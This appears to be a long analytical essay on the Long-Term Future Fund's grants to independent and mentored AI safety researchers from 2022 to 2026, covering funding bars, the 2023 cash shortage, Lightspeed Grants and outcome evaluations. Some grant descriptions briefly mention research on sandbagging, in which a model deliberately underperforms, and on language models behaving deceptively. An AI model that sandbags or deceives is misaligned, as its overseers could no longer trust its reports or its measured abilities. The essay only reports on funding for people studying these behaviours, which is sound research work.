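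Linch Zhang later had doubts about anonymous grants because Zhang felt they had drifted from their original purpose, which was to protect people with sensitive personal reasons and, less often, research that would be dangerous to publish. Zhang had recently recommended a $17,000 grant of the second kind, for work on the security risks of new biotechnology, after relying on outside advisers more than Zhang would have liked. Zhang and the grantee agreed to publish part of the reasoning so that donors would have some idea of what their money had funded.

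## Late 2022–2023: less money and a higher bar

The FTX Future Fund closed when FTX collapsed in November 2022. The fund had let people outside its staff recommend grants, and one commenter had heard a rumour that there were between 100 and 200 of these people. Any of them could have recommended a grant for someone hoping to start in alignment research.

The LTFF soon had more work and fewer people to do it. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, Asya Bergal wrote that applications increased after the collapse, and that each decision became harder and more important because there was less money elsewhere. At least one manager was overwhelmingly busy with the aftermath, and another, Rebecca Kagan, left because of her extra work on the board of Effective Ventures. Bergal thought the fund had become significantly less reliable in the eight months since the collapse. The mean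 reply time over the fund's history had reached 54 days, nearly twice the recent median, which suggests that a few people had waited a very long time. Bergal changed the application form to encourage anyone with an urgent request to try other funders as well, although there were now fewer of them.

The managers also raised the funding bar from 2.0 to 2.5, although the LTFF could still pay for its grants. Bergal estimated the new level from how much money remained across the whole field and which projects still needed it. Bergal and colleagues calculated that the new bar would have excluded 28% of the grants made earlier in 2022, assuming that the managers had applied the same scoring standard throughout. That is a fairly strong assumption because the fund's managers changed so often, but these grants had scored close to the bar, where the managers scored most carefully.

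Open Philanthropy, the largest funder, also became stricter. According to a commenter on one of the LTFF's appeals for donations, about half of Open Philanthropy's earlier grants aimed at the long-term future would not have met its new bar. People the LTFF turned down therefore could not count on Open Philanthropy to fund them instead.

### The LTFF's own cash shortage

The LTFF ran short of cash itself in mid-2023, partly because it had spent more than it received the year before. The Long-Term Future Fund (2023) reported that it had made about 250 grants worth roughly $10 million in 2022, but donors had given it only $7.4 million. (EA Funds elsewhere put the 2022 grants at $12 million, which would make the gap larger.)

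The Long-Term Future Fund did not normally save money from year to year. In good years it looked for more applications and lowered its bar, and in bad years it raised the bar or sent applicants to other donors. The managers did not consider themselves experts on when the field would most need money, and they thought donors could invest unspent money better than a charity could. Donors had also complained about funds that were slow to spend. These reasons are sensible, but the policy made an applicant's chances depend heavily on the year in which they applied.

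Donations fell in 2023. EA Funds attributed this partly to poor returns on cryptocurrency and technology shares. Its director, Caleb Parikh, admitted that he had spent relatively little time keeping donors involved. The LTFF spent about $1 million a month from March to May. On 3 July it had $992,870 in reserve, enough for about one more month.

At the same time, the fund was trying to depend less on Open Philanthropy, which had provided nearly half of its money in 2022. The two organisations had become entangled. Bergal chaired the fund while working at Open Philanthropy, and her supervisor there, Claire Zabel, sat on the board of one of the Effective Ventures charities and regularly advised Parikh. Some LTFF managers wanted to give Open Philanthropy's views more weight in funding decisions than Open Philanthropy's own evaluator thought necessary. After the Future Fund closed, both sides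 became keener to have a visibly independent funder. They hoped that small projects would then depend less on a single source of money, and that people would feel freer to disagree with Open Philanthropy.

Open Philanthropy therefore replaced its fixed grant with a temporary match. For six months it would give the LTFF $2 for every $1 from other donors, up to $3.5 million. Zabel warned donors not to treat the match as a strong endorsement, and said Open Philanthropy would otherwise probably spend the money on its other grants in the same area.

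The value of the match to a donor depended on how good those other grants were. If a donor gives $1, another $2 moves from Open Philanthropy to the LTFF. If a dollar spent by Open Philanthropy does *v* times as much good as a dollar spent by the LTFF, the donation does as much good as 1 + 2(1 − *v*) dollars spent by the LTFF. One participant in the discussion gave the examples of *v* = 0.9, which makes the donation worth $1.20, and *v* = 0.1, which makes it worth $2.80.

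EA Funds wanted the LTFF to spend $1 million a month, but expected it to receive only about $120,000 a month in donations, or $360,000 with Open Philanthropy's match. It first calculated that another $1.27 million in donations over six months would close the gap. That calculation relied on almost $4 million from Open Philanthropy, which had offered $3.5 million. In an appeal on 29 August, Parikh and Zhang raised the figure to $2 million, which included $200,000 for running costs. The first $1.05 million would use up the match, and the rest would be unmatched.

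In the meantime, the managers put on hold about 40% of the grants that passed the bar, starting with the lowest-scoring. They expected to make several of these grants once they had raised more money. Some applicants did not know about the hold. One reader had just spoken to an applicant who had never heard of it, and the reader suspected that it applied to them. The applicant who waited four months for an answer had not received notice of a hold either. For someone choosing between a grant and a job, not knowing can be worse than a refusal, because a refusal lets them take the job.

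By August the bar had risen to 2.9. Zhang and colleagues later wrote that it had gone up a few times because of the shortage and peaked around September, but they did not give the peak figure.

Habryka thought the next $1.3 million, including the match, would pay for some of the best opportunities he had seen as a grantmaker. Many came from people who had just finished SERI MATS and wanted to continue their research, and these applications were urgent and better than usual. But he had reservations about the LTFF and was unsure about the value of giving it more than about $2 million. Lawrence Chan, a guest manager, had looked through a batch of AI safety applications and wanted to fund between a third and a half of them, but the fund was on course to approve far fewer.

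Some donors asked how urgent the need was. Parikh guessed that $100 given immediately was as useful to the fund as $140 three months later. One donor found this hard to believe, since most of the grants were stipends for six to twelve months and the fund could pay half of each stipend at once and the rest when larger donations arrived. Zhang replied that independent research was already hard on a twelve-month grant. He predicted that with only three months guaranteed, many grantees would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and others would leave for universities or companies. The donor accepted that paying in full was better for each researcher, but would still rather fund 14 people in instalments than ten up front.

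If Parikh's figure was right, the donor had a good case, because four extra researchers would justify a lot of inconvenience. But Zhang doubted the figure and pointed out that the fund could not plan around donations that nobody had promised. A researcher who accepted the first instalment would also have been risking their own income on those donations.

Another potential donor wrote that they would have sent $300,000 to $400,000 that day if they had not worried that AI safety funding helped advance AI. Several managers replied in a separate discussion but could not offer strong assurances that the fund's work was doing good.

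The appeal worked fairly well. By 13 September the LTFF had raised about $1.1 million, or $3.3 million with the match, enough for about $550,000 of grants a month. By 21 December donors had used up the match. The managers could then lower the bar, and by spring 2024 it was back to about its early 2023 level.

### Who fell below the bar

To show donors what their money would buy, the Long-Term Future Fund sorted its fictional applications by how much it might have to spend over six months. The table lists the examples of individuals doing or preparing for AI safety research. Each row adds to the ones above it.

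| Money for six months | Bar | Applicants the fund might add |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Above 2.9 | Highly recommended theoretical computer science PhD graduate, to study new failures of advanced models for a year ($55,000) |
| $1 million | Above 2.9 | Physics PhD student, to move into AI safety over four months ($7,500); machine learning PhD, to develop a new approach to interpretability for a year ($120,000) |
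| $5 million | 2.5 | Recent machine learning master's graduate, to work on safety evaluations with a senior researcher for nine months ($75,000); cybersecurity PhD graduate, to learn about AI safety and do research ($50 an hour) |
| $7.5 million | 2.0 | Computer science PhD graduate with little to show for an earlier grant, to move into agent foundations for a year ($85,000) |
| $10 million | Below 2.0 | Junior software engineer, to continue alignment research at a notable institution for six months ($40,000) |

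The August bar of 2.9 fell between the second and third rows. The master's graduate and the cybersecurity researcher would have received grants in the spring but might not have in August, even though both had relevant degrees and the graduate had a senior collaborator.

The higher bar did not shut out every newcomer to the field. The physics student, who was only beginning to move into AI safety, ranked above the master's graduate. Cost may be part of the reason, because the student asked for less than $1,900 a month and the graduate for more than $8,300, but the managers blended details from several applications, which makes this hard to confirm. One reader also pointed out that choosing examples at random, regardless of grant size, could overstate small grants' share of the fund's spending.

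Zhang's typical borderline applicant, a recent graduate with some interest in the field but no exceptional record, represents a whole class of real applications. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would score just above 2.0 and a bit below 2.5. Such a graduate could therefore expect a grant in October 2022 but a refusal in December. The LTFF's cash shortage made no difference to them, because the first rise in the bar had already excluded them. They would probably still have been refused in spring 2024, when the bar had come down again.

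Zero on the managers' scale stood for a grant no better than burning the money, so a refusal at 2.3 meant that they expected the grant to do some good, but less than others would.

It is debatable how much the field lost by turning these graduates away. Parikh and Zhang acknowledged in their appeal that small grants supported a community of grantseekers who might be more useful in technology companies, policy or universities. Some of those refused would have taken such jobs, and a few may have returned to alignment with better skills. But the managers knew least about the people at the bottom of their list, and a new graduate has had little time to build an exceptional record. If, as the managers believed, a few grantees account for most of the good a fund does, some of those grantees may look unremarkable when they first apply.

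### Fewer grants from more applications

*May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh et al., 2024) gives figures for the eleven months that included the worst of the shortage. The table compares them with those for the previous sixteen months.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants paid | 327 | 141 |
| Money paid | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Grants per month | 20.4 | 12.8 |
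| Money per month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Average grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Accepted, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |
| Accepted, including desk rejections | 37.4% | 19.3% |

Grants per month fell by 37%, and money granted per month fell by 36%. The real falls may have been slightly larger, because the later list includes 11 awards dated April 2024. If that list's totals were spread over twelve months, the falls would be 43% and 41%.

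The average grant hardly changed, so the fund seems to have saved money by supporting fewer people rather than by paying each person less. The averages are not conclusive, since they also depend on how long the grants lasted and include grants to organisations. In the report by Bergal and colleagues, Habryka had written that it might be right to cut stipends substantially and accept the loss of some talented people, so that the field could cope better with sudden falls in funding. He was very unsure about this, partly because growing public concern about AI might bring in new donors.

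A fall in applications cannot explain the fall in grants. In the later period the fund decided on 825 applications, or 75 a month. The earlier acceptance rate of 37.4% implies about 870 decisions, or 55 a month, if the fund calculated that rate from the 327 grants it paid. Some of the later decisions probably cleared a backlog, but new applications had been rising too. At the earlier rate, the managers would have approved about 309 of the 825 applications. They approved 159, and had paid 141 of those grants by the time of the report.

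The applications do not seem to have got worse, either. Parikh and Zhang thought the applications had improved, and estimated that funding everything above the old bar of 2.0 would have cost $7.5 million over six months, or $1.25 million a month. That is over 60% more than the fund had spent per month in the earlier period. They were asking for donations at the time, so they had a reason to rate applicants highly. But Chan's estimate of a third to a half supports their view, since it is not far below the share of fully assessed applications that the fund used to accept.

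This leaves the higher bar as the main explanation, and a rough calculation can separate its two causes. The bar was 2.0 for about ten of the sixteen months before May 2023 and 2.5 for the other six. If the first rise cut acceptances by 28%, an overall rate of 37.4% implies that the fund accepted about 42% of applications before November 2022 and about 30% from then until May 2023. The later rate of 19.3% is another 11 percentage points lower. On these figures, roughly half the fall came from the managers' judgement that money was scarcer across the field, and the other half came after the LTFF itself began to run short.

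The hold can be used to check the second half. Removing the lowest 40% of grants from a 30% acceptance rate leaves 18%, close to the actual 19.3%. The match is partly luck, because the hold was temporary and the bar had come down by the end of the period. The managers also became stricter about some interpretability research for reasons other than money, which would explain a little of the fall in the acceptance rate.

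The dates of the awards also suggest that a shortage of cash limited grantmaking in late 2023. Zhang and colleagues list eight awards dated September, worth about $165,000 in total. In October, after the first donations from the appeal had arrived, the fund made 19 awards worth about $514,000. These totals leave out a few grants without a published date, and some of the October awards may have been decisions that the managers had delayed.

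Most of the additional refusals came after a full assessment, and the share of desk rejections fell from about a quarter to 19%. The managers had earlier fully assessed about two applications for every one they accepted, and now they assessed more than four. The shortage of money therefore worsened the shortage of time that Bergal had described, because the managers spent more of their few hours a week on applicants they turned down.

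## 2023–2026: new funders and a turn to mentored projects

In June 2023, while the LTFF was running out of cash, Oliver Habryka opened Lightspeed Grants, another source of money for individuals. It planned to give away $5 million, with Jaan Tallinn as its main funder, and accepted requests from $5,000 to $5 million. Habryka had spent more than five years making grants and thought the usual process was hard on applicants. Even for a small idea, a funder could take months to answer without sending updates, and donors often waited to see whether somebody else would pay first.

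Lightspeed asked people to describe their project plainly, which Habryka expected to take one or two hours. Anyone likely to put it off could fill in the form during a weekly call with the organisers. One reader pointed out that Lightspeed also asked for a budget including payroll taxes, and that working out the taxes alone could take more than two hours. Habryka told people who were unsure to apply anyway.

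Most applicants could expect an answer within 60 days, around the start of August. Those who needed money sooner could ask for a decision within 14 days. Members of an existing programme at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) made these faster decisions, and each had a budget to spend on their own judgement. Lightspeed would later review their grants and raise or cut each member's budget according to how valuable the grants looked.

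For the main round, about five evaluators each estimated how much good another dollar would do for each project at different levels of funding, and the funders decided how much money each evaluator would direct. A computer program worked out what each evaluator would fund alone, split the cost of any project that several had chosen, and let them spend the savings on their next choices. If four evaluators had each put $1,000 into one project, for example, each would pay $250 and get $750 back.

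Lightspeed received about 600 requests totaling roughly $150 million. Habryka found $15–20 million of grants that met the standard he had used at the LTFF and the SFF, and thought he could have found another $5–10 million with more time. The final recommendations totaled $9.62 million, nearly twice the amount originally planned. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists them in 95 rows of the table for its own round. If each row represents one request, Lightspeed accepted about 16%, a slightly lower share than the LTFF accepted over the following months.

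In late July, Lightspeed told more than 200 people who had opted into both routes that the fast one had closed and that they would probably hear back by 14 August. One applicant was still waiting months later because the email had bounced. In a later forum thread, *I’m interested to know why we haven’t seen Lightspeed Grants again?*, one commenter thought the decisions had taken much longer than expected but that Lightspeed had handled the delay far better than the LTFF. The commenter valued the clear date because they saw uncertainty as the real problem for applicants. Habryka recalled that the main decisions came out on time or perhaps a week or two late.

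### How much Lightspeed gave to individuals

The SFF's table doesn't identify which of Lightspeed's recipients were individuals, but 50 rows, excluding one for a professor's laboratory, have labels that begin with a surname, such as "Farnik Interpretability". They total about $3.87 million, or 40% of the money. This overstates the support for independent researchers, because the largest of the 50 grants was $404,200 for AI safety litigation, and others paid for a conference and for hiring an assistant.

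Eighteen of the 50 rows have labels that plainly describe alignment or safety research, or training for it. These grants total about $1.49 million and average roughly $83,000, more than twice the LTFF's average. Only one of the labels, for a $10,600 grant, mentions upskilling. The true number of research grants is probably higher, since some labels are hard to interpret. For example, "Bloom's Trajectory Models Study", a $52,000 grant, is probably Joseph Bloom's work on decision transformers.

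Lightspeed paid in two tranches. Ten of the 50 rows show nothing in the first tranche and a total of $651,000 in the second. Habryka said that additional money received after the first decisions had allowed him to reverse some rejections, so several of these applicants were probably rejected at first.

All 50 rows show zero in the column for the SFF's own recommendations, which went to organisations and organised groups. Lightspeed therefore gave individuals a source of funding that Tallinn's larger programme did not offer. But his money also went to mentoring. The same table shows $885,000 for MATS and $282,300 for MATS London, together nearly 80% of the total for the 18 research and training rows.

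### Why there was no second round

Lightspeed had not run again by the time of the forum exchange, and Habryka gave several reasons. The round had taken about eight months of staff time at Lightcone, much of it his own, and each of the five evaluators had received $20,000. He thought Lightcone could not sustain the program without about $500,000 a year for running costs. Open Philanthropy had told Lightcone that it would pay only for its work on LessWrong, and soon stopped paying for that too. FTX was also suing Lightcone, which made it awkward to distribute millions of dollars.

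Half a million dollars is only about 5% of what the round distributed. Donors seem to have been more willing to pay for grants than for the work of choosing them. The LTFF had a similar problem, with managers who could spare only a few hours a week. Making quick, courteous decisions on hundreds of small requests takes a lot of skilled time that has to be paid for.

Manifund's regranting, which also began in 2023, avoided most of this work by letting one person decide. A regrantor can fund a newcomer they already know without persuading a committee, much as the SFF's fast grantmakers could. Manifund publishes all its grants, so outsiders can see who received the money and who chose them, which they cannot do with the LTFF's anonymous grants. Regranting does little for a newcomer whom no regrantor has heard of, and it lacks a second opinion that might catch a mistake.

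### From self-study to extension grants

The eight weeks of MATS were often too short to finish a research project, so extension grants paid fellows to continue, usually for three to six months. This could replace private study, as in Jonathan Ng's case. In May 2023, nine months after paying Ng to keep studying, the LTFF gave Ng $32,650 to continue a MATS project. The project extended the same paper on detecting what language models believe that Larsen's team of four was working on.

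Two of the LTFF's tables allow a rough comparison between 2022 and the twelve months from May 2023. The count covers grants to individuals for technical AI safety work, excluding university degrees. A grant counts as mentored if its description mentions work during or after MATS, or names an established researcher the grantee would work with. It counts as self-directed study if the description has no such mentor and mentions upskilling, a course, a test of the person's suitability or a move into the field. The 2022 figures come from the report by Bergal and colleagues, and the later ones from Zhang and colleagues.

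| | January to December 2022 | May 2023 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Work during or after MATS | 4 grants, $238,000 | 16 grants, $477,000 |
| Other work with a named researcher | 1 grant, $12,000 | 5 grants, $209,000 |
| Self-directed study | 30 grants, $765,000 | 13 grants, $267,000 |

In 2022 the fund made six self-directed study grants for every mentored one. In the later period it made more mentored grants than study grants, and spent over two and a half times as much on the mentored ones. Some grant descriptions could fit either category, but reclassifying a few grants would not reverse the change.

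The comparison somewhat exaggerates the shift. Descriptions in the later table are often several sentences long, which leaves more room to mention a mentor. MATS was also new in 2022 and had few graduates who could apply. The increase in extension grants may therefore reflect who was applying as much as what the managers wanted.

The dates help to separate this shift from the shortage of money. Seven of the 13 study grants came in June 2023, and only five came later. Seven of the 16 MATS grants came in March and April 2024, when the funding bar had fallen again. If the shortage alone explained the shift, study grants should have recovered that spring along with the others. Perhaps they didn't recover because the bar was still higher than it had been for most of 2022.

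The spring 2024 extension grants paid for fairly specific experiments. Arjun Panickssery received $34,100 to study the safety implications of language models recognising themselves. Teunis van der Weij received $30,458 for research on personas and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Yoav Tzfati received $62,150 to test debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other to help a weaker judge find the right answer. Tzfati planned to begin with simple mathematics problems and look for ways the method could fail.

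Some experienced grantees also moved towards MATS. Garrett Baker received $96,000 for a year of alignment research in October 2022 and $17,500 for a three-month extension in March 2024. Aidan Ewart received $7,929 for part-time independent research in October 2023 and $23,159 for an extension five months later. Codruta Lugoj received $7,537 in September 2023 for self-study in research engineering, hoping to join the next MATS group or become an alignment researcher.

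An extension grant is easier to assess than a plan for private study because a mentor has watched the applicant work for weeks and the project already has some results. Support after the grant varied, though. One anonymous grantee received $7,400 to continue part-time under Neel Nanda, whereas Chris Mathwin received $28,325 for independent projects after MATS, with no mentor named. Someone in Mathwin's position had a better start than most independent researchers but might then work in much the same way.

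Caleb Parikh was puzzled that organisations did not run larger internship programmes of their own, since many established researchers wanted help. His best guess was that MATS ran its programme much better than most organisations would at their first attempt. MATS often found accommodation for its fellows and put a lot of effort into their community.

### A stricter line on interpretability

Many of the fund's grantees had worked on mechanistic interpretability. The field suited people working alone because they could do useful experiments on small models and choose problems from published lists. Some grantees had also contributed to the sparse autoencoder work that drew wide attention in 2023.

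After that success, the managers raised their bar for grants on the subject. They had decided that other funders and employers now neglected it less, partly because of what their own grantees had found, and they wanted to encourage people to work on other parts of AI safety. Zhang and colleagues describe the change as mild to moderate, and many of the managers still encouraged people to enter the field.

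The reasoning is sound for a fund that looks for gaps, because a stipend adds less if a company will hire someone to do the work. But companies help only the people they hire. A beginner who had spent six months learning interpretability in 2023 might have been too inexperienced for those jobs and also less likely than before to get an LTFF grant.

The managers continued to fund interpretability research. In March 2024 they gave an anonymous grantee $275,000 for a research platform for interpreting language models, the largest grant in their table. Sviatoslav Chalnev received $35,000 in July 2023 for interpretability research and open-source tools, then $40,000 in April 2024 for six more months. The stated aim of his second grant was to add more speculative ideas to alignment research, which would have helped his application under the new policy.

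### Applications close to the bar

In November 2023 Parikh and Zhang published ten fictional applications, each based on up to three real ones, that the LTFF would narrowly have refused for lack of money. The requests totalled $467,000. In one, an engineer with seven years' experience at prominent technology companies wanted $50,000, half his previous salary, to spend six months running interpretability experiments on a Go-playing program, taking courses and preparing for interviews at AI safety organisations.

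Another applicant, who had written several well-received posts, wanted $130,000 for a year of independent research. A third wanted $50,000 for nine months to build lie detectors for language models. This person's earlier, smaller grant from the fund had gone fairly well but was not among the top 5% of the previous year's results, and it did not secure them a second grant.

One reader asked whether the fund ever offered less money to bring an application above the bar. The managers did this fairly regularly, but many applicants had other options that made even a 20% cut unattractive. Another reader worried that the list would discourage people and suggested adding some applications that had narrowly succeeded. The managers replied that these looked much the same. By spring 2024 the bar had fallen far enough that Zhang and colleagues told donors to read the ten listed applications as grants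 the fund would narrowly accept, so the engineer's prospects had improved within about six months.

The Long-Term Future Fund published a similar list in December 2024, with nine fictional applications from the previous six months. This time it included both applications it had narrowly accepted and ones it had narrowly refused, without marking which were which. A reader complained that this made the fund's standard hard to judge.

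None of the nine wanted money just to learn or to change career, and the people behind all four technical AI safety projects had already published research. One, an independent researcher, wanted $60,000 to spend six months studying how language models might behave deceptively once they recognise that circumstances have changed. Another, who had a full-time job in industry, asked for $6,000 to spend weekends trying to replace parts of a language model with short programs that people could read.

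In 2022 the fund could use a recent graduate with a reading group and a study plan as an example of a borderline applicant, but by late 2024 its examples near the borderline were people with papers. The examples are composites chosen by the fund, and the earlier list had only one technical career changer, so the difference between the lists is weak evidence on its own, though it is consistent with the table of grants.

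### The argument over independence

When a reader asked why the LTFF funded so little work on AI policy, Parikh answered that few people applied for it, and that he did not think this was clearly bad. He often thought that a job in an existing organisation would suit applicants better than working alone or founding something new, and he was grateful that policy organisations could take on many junior people who would otherwise have needed grants. On this view, a large number of independent researchers is partly a sign that a field doesn't yet have enough organisations to employ them.

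Thomas Larsen took a similar general view when he urged Bloom to apply for jobs. Beginners have the most to gain from supervision because they don't know which ideas others have already tried or which odd results are bugs in their code. A colleague can tell them the same day, but someone working alone on a six-month stipend may spend weeks finding out. Support matters as well as feedback. When the managers assessed Gabriel Mukobi, they thought a master's student would face fewer personal downsides than an independent researcher, because universities offer more social support and mental health safeguards.

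Larsen still recommended Bloom's grant. Whatever benefits a job offers on average, an applicant without a job offer can't get them. Parikh himself said that there were only a handful of active organisations on the technical side, unlike in policy, and MATS could not take everyone who qualified. For those left out, the alternative to a grant might be ordinary software work or a few more months of applications.

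Independent research would arguably also be worth funding even if there were many more jobs. Mentors tend to choose people who want to work on their kind of problem, so a funder that requires a mentor lets a fairly small group decide which ideas get tried. One commenter on PIBBSS, the fellowship for people from other fields, expected highly selective programmes to lose intellectual variety, because the most competent applicants by the usual measures are not the most varied. Someone who wants to work on a neglected subject such as Bloom's might not find a mentor.

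Some research may even need to happen outside an institution. Zhang thought the anonymous grantee studying the security of new biotechnology could work discreetly, which would be hard in a university where careers depend on publishing. That freedom also makes the work harder to check, and Zhang would have been much more worried if the grantee had not been well connected to others in the field.

The mentored programmes also depended on mentors who had worked independently, and there would have been fewer of them if funders had insisted on supervisors from the start. John Wentworth, who had lived on grants for years, was one of the first seven MATS mentors the LTFF paid for. Nicholas Kees Dupuis received $120,000 from the LTFF in March 2023 for a year of research on making language models useful to alignment researchers. A month later the fund gave Quentin Feuillade-Montixi $32,000 for a four-month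 MATS extension with Dupuis as one of two mentors.

The work on sparse autoencoders supports both the case for independent grants and the case for mentored projects and organisations. Logan Smith came to work on them because six-month stipends let him change direction. However, Hoagy Cunningham, the first author of the paper, was in MATS during part of the project and received $35,923 to finish a draft there and continue afterwards. The senior researcher's view that Anthropic's version was far more convincing is, in effect, an argument for organisations, which can turn a promising idea into evidence that others will build on.

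The case for supervision is strongest for beginners, who were the main recipients of study grants in 2022, while the case for independence is strongest for people who already have an idea that nobody else is pursuing and enough skill to test it. The LTFF's later grants roughly follow this division. It gave David Udell $80,000 for a year of alignment research and renewed Wentworth's funding, while more of its money for newcomers went to those with a mentor. This approach leaves out beginners with unusual ideas, because their ideas don't fit the work mentors want help with and they have no track record to show a fund manager.

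### The loss of open applications

By 2024 the LTFF had steadier management. Zhang had joined EA Funds full-time to work mainly on the fund, and hoped to find institutions and larger donors who could give it a longer reserve, but the fund was still asking the public for money that December. When the LTFF's closure was announced in August 2026, EA Funds was planning a new AI fund.

Lightcone meanwhile returned to grantmaking with a new platform, Lightcone Commons (*lightcone commons*). It built this on software that had already helped distribute over $100 million through the SFF and Lightspeed. On the platform, donors can find projects, split the cost with others, and rely on evaluators who assess applications and look for new opportunities. They can join or leave at any time without committing money in advance.

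This should help with two of the problems Habryka described in 2023: donors waiting for each other and donors paying twice for the same thing. But it gives someone who needs six months' rent less certainty than Lightspeed or the LTFF did. Lightspeed had a fixed deadline and an expected date for its answers, and the LTFF had a pool of money that its managers could spend when a good application arrived. On a platform where donors promise nothing beforehand, an independent researcher can get an evaluator's approval and still have to wait for somebody to pay.

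Habryka recommended the SFF's fast grants as by far the best option for people who needed an answer quickly. But all of the SFF's own recommendations in its late 2023 round went to organisations and groups, most of them through a charity. A researcher without an institution might first have to find one willing to receive the money.

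## What became of the grantees

The most systematic public check on the LTFF's grantees covers only the fund's early rounds. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, looked at the grants from November 2018 and April 2019. By then, every project had had at least two years to produce something. Sempere rated 23 grants and left out five more, worth $195,000, because of possible conflicts of interest. For each grant, he briefly searched Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, then judged whether the project had achieved the fund's stated purpose, or something about as valuable if the plan had changed.

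| Rating | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, and they received 41% of the money. Sempere put the success rate at 30 to 40%. Excluding the six grants he could find little about, 65% did at least as well as expected. He first took a lack of information online as a sign of failure, but when he followed up some of these grants, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find. The true rate is therefore probably above 48%, though nobody knows by how much.

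Sempere found the result a little disappointing, but thought it might mean the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One reader thought instead that a fund looking for rare, large successes should have had more failures. The ratings don't show which view is right, because they measure whether each grant did what it was meant to do, not how much good it did. Another reader pointed out that they would look the same if 99% of the benefit had come from a single grant.

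Grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do performed significantly better. Sempere told a reader that most individuals with a research direction had done visibly well and that the rest seemed to have had vaguer plans, though he admitted he might be calling those plans vague because they had failed. This somewhat supports the managers' habit of funding people with a track record. It provides almost no evidence about beginners, because the sample contained only one upskilling grant.

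Sempere kept most of the individual ratings private because his judgements were speculative and a bad rating might hurt someone who had taken a reasonable risk. One of the two he published was for Robert Miles, whose videos had gone from about 20,000 views each to an average of 107,000. Sempere rated the grant more successful than expected, but said its value probably depended on whether the videos produced researchers, donors or some wider change, which he could not measure.

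### The evaluations the fund planned

In 2023 a reader asked the LTFF what share of its upskilling grantees were doing useful work several years later. A manager replied that the fund had nothing public, but that light internal checks suggested the grants were often pretty useful for getting people into valuable work sooner, sometimes in a different area from the one they had studied. The manager hoped to have figures to share within a few months, and wanted outside groups to do most of the larger evaluation to reduce bias. The manager also said there was little long-term data because the fund had been making these grants for only a year or two. The reader pointed to the 2019 grant to Orpheus Lummis, and the manager agreed to tell the evaluation team about the early cases.

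A year later, a manager said the fund had commissioned some evaluations but had been "unhappy with the results". The manager did not explain why, and donors who can't see the evaluations can't tell whether the fund objected to weak methods or to unflattering findings. The manager thought better evaluations should be a priority for the second half of 2024. No evaluation of the upskilling grants seems to have appeared by October 2026, two months after the fund announced its closure.

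One donor suggested spending 2% of the fund's money on an outside evaluator, and another thought 2–8% reasonable but doubted that funders would want to pay it. For the 327 grants made between January 2022 and April 2023, 2% would have been about $243,000, or roughly $740 per grant. That would pay for a search like Sempere's and a conversation with the grantee, which would provide far more information than the public has about nearly all of these grants.

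Giving What We Can, an outside group that advises donors, reviewed the LTFF as a grantmaker but did not follow its grantees to see how their projects turned out. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), the fund had high-quality applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but needed to record its reasoning better and reply faster. Giving What We Can named it a top-rated fund and decided to give it half the budget of a new fund for catastrophic risks. The reviewers were deciding where additional donations should go. They spent about ten working days on each organisation, including planning, and had limited access to information.

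### What people in the field credit

Another approach is to ask people who already work in the field how they got there. Open Philanthropy did this in 2020 and 2023, when it surveyed people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Respondents included staff at AI companies and safety organisations, as well as promising people early in their careers. *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (Bergal, 2026) gives results for the 329 people in the 2023 survey, who each named the four most important influences on their careers without a list to choose from.

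A quarter named a university group, 20% named the careers charity 80,000 Hours, and 12% named effective altruism conferences. Fourteen people (4%) named Open Philanthropy and six (2%) named MATS. The LTFF does not appear in the published table, where the least common entries have five mentions each.

The grants may still have made a difference. Someone who has decided to work on alignment and then gets six months' rent will probably remember the book or friend that persuaded them, even if they could not have made the change without the money. The survey covered fields besides AI, and many of the people who received study grants in 2022 had barely started their careers. Still, the survey suggests that the grants rarely gave people the idea of entering the field and mostly helped those who already had it.

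A larger problem for judging the grants is that the sample consists of people who were in the field or on their way into it. It can show what successful entrants had in common, but not how many people who had the same help gave up. Bergal also had a stake in the findings, since her team paid for many of the programmes that respondents named, and 60% of respondents named at least one.

Bergal also asked some people whose work she considers especially valuable how they had come to do it. Marius Hobbhahn, the doctoral student who had warned that experiences of independent research vary widely, began doing safety research on the side in 2022 with an LTFF grant. He then paused his doctorate, joined MATS in early 2023 and concluded that nobody was testing AI systems for the kind of deception that worried him most. He founded Apollo, an organisation that runs such tests. Another person she asked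 was mentored by John Wentworth in the first MATS programme and now helps to lead MATS. The LTFF contributed a little to that too, because it had supported Wentworth for years.

How much credit the LTFF deserves for Apollo is hard to determine. Hobbhahn had been preparing for safety work since 2015, and he took part in MATS between receiving the grant and founding Apollo. If the LTFF, MATS and the person who first gave him a book about AI each claimed Apollo as their success, donors adding up those claims would count it three times.

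### One study grant from the inside

Some grantees published their own accounts. *Reflections on my 5-month alignment upskilling grant* is by a software engineer with three to four years' experience, little mathematics and almost no machine learning. The engineer proposed three budgets to the LTFF, at 50%, 75% and 100% of their pay as a contractor, and received the 75% budget plus money for tutors and computing.

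The engineer planned to do about 25 hours of concentrated work a week and managed about 20. In five months they took a first course in linear algebra, reproduced several reinforcement-learning algorithms, built a transformer from scratch and completed about three-quarters of a demanding engineering course. They also wrote an explanation of one algorithm that a training programme later used as teaching material, and started a discussion group in Brisbane. At the end they won a place at MATS, alongside at least three doctoral students from top-20 universities.

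The engineer, whose plan had left one subfield open, thought they probably wouldn't have got into MATS without switching from reinforcement learning to transformers. Tutors also helped, as did early advice from people at laboratories, who said that much of the mathematics could wait. Someone with the same stipend but no one to ask might have spent the first two months studying the wrong material.

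This is about as good a result as could be expected five months into a study grant. The engineer believed it would have taken much longer without the money, which is plausible for someone who would otherwise have been working full time. But the account ends before MATS in Berkeley, when the engineer still hoped to become a research engineer and had a second round of funding as a fallback. It may also be unrepresentative, because people whose five months went badly have less reason to write about them.

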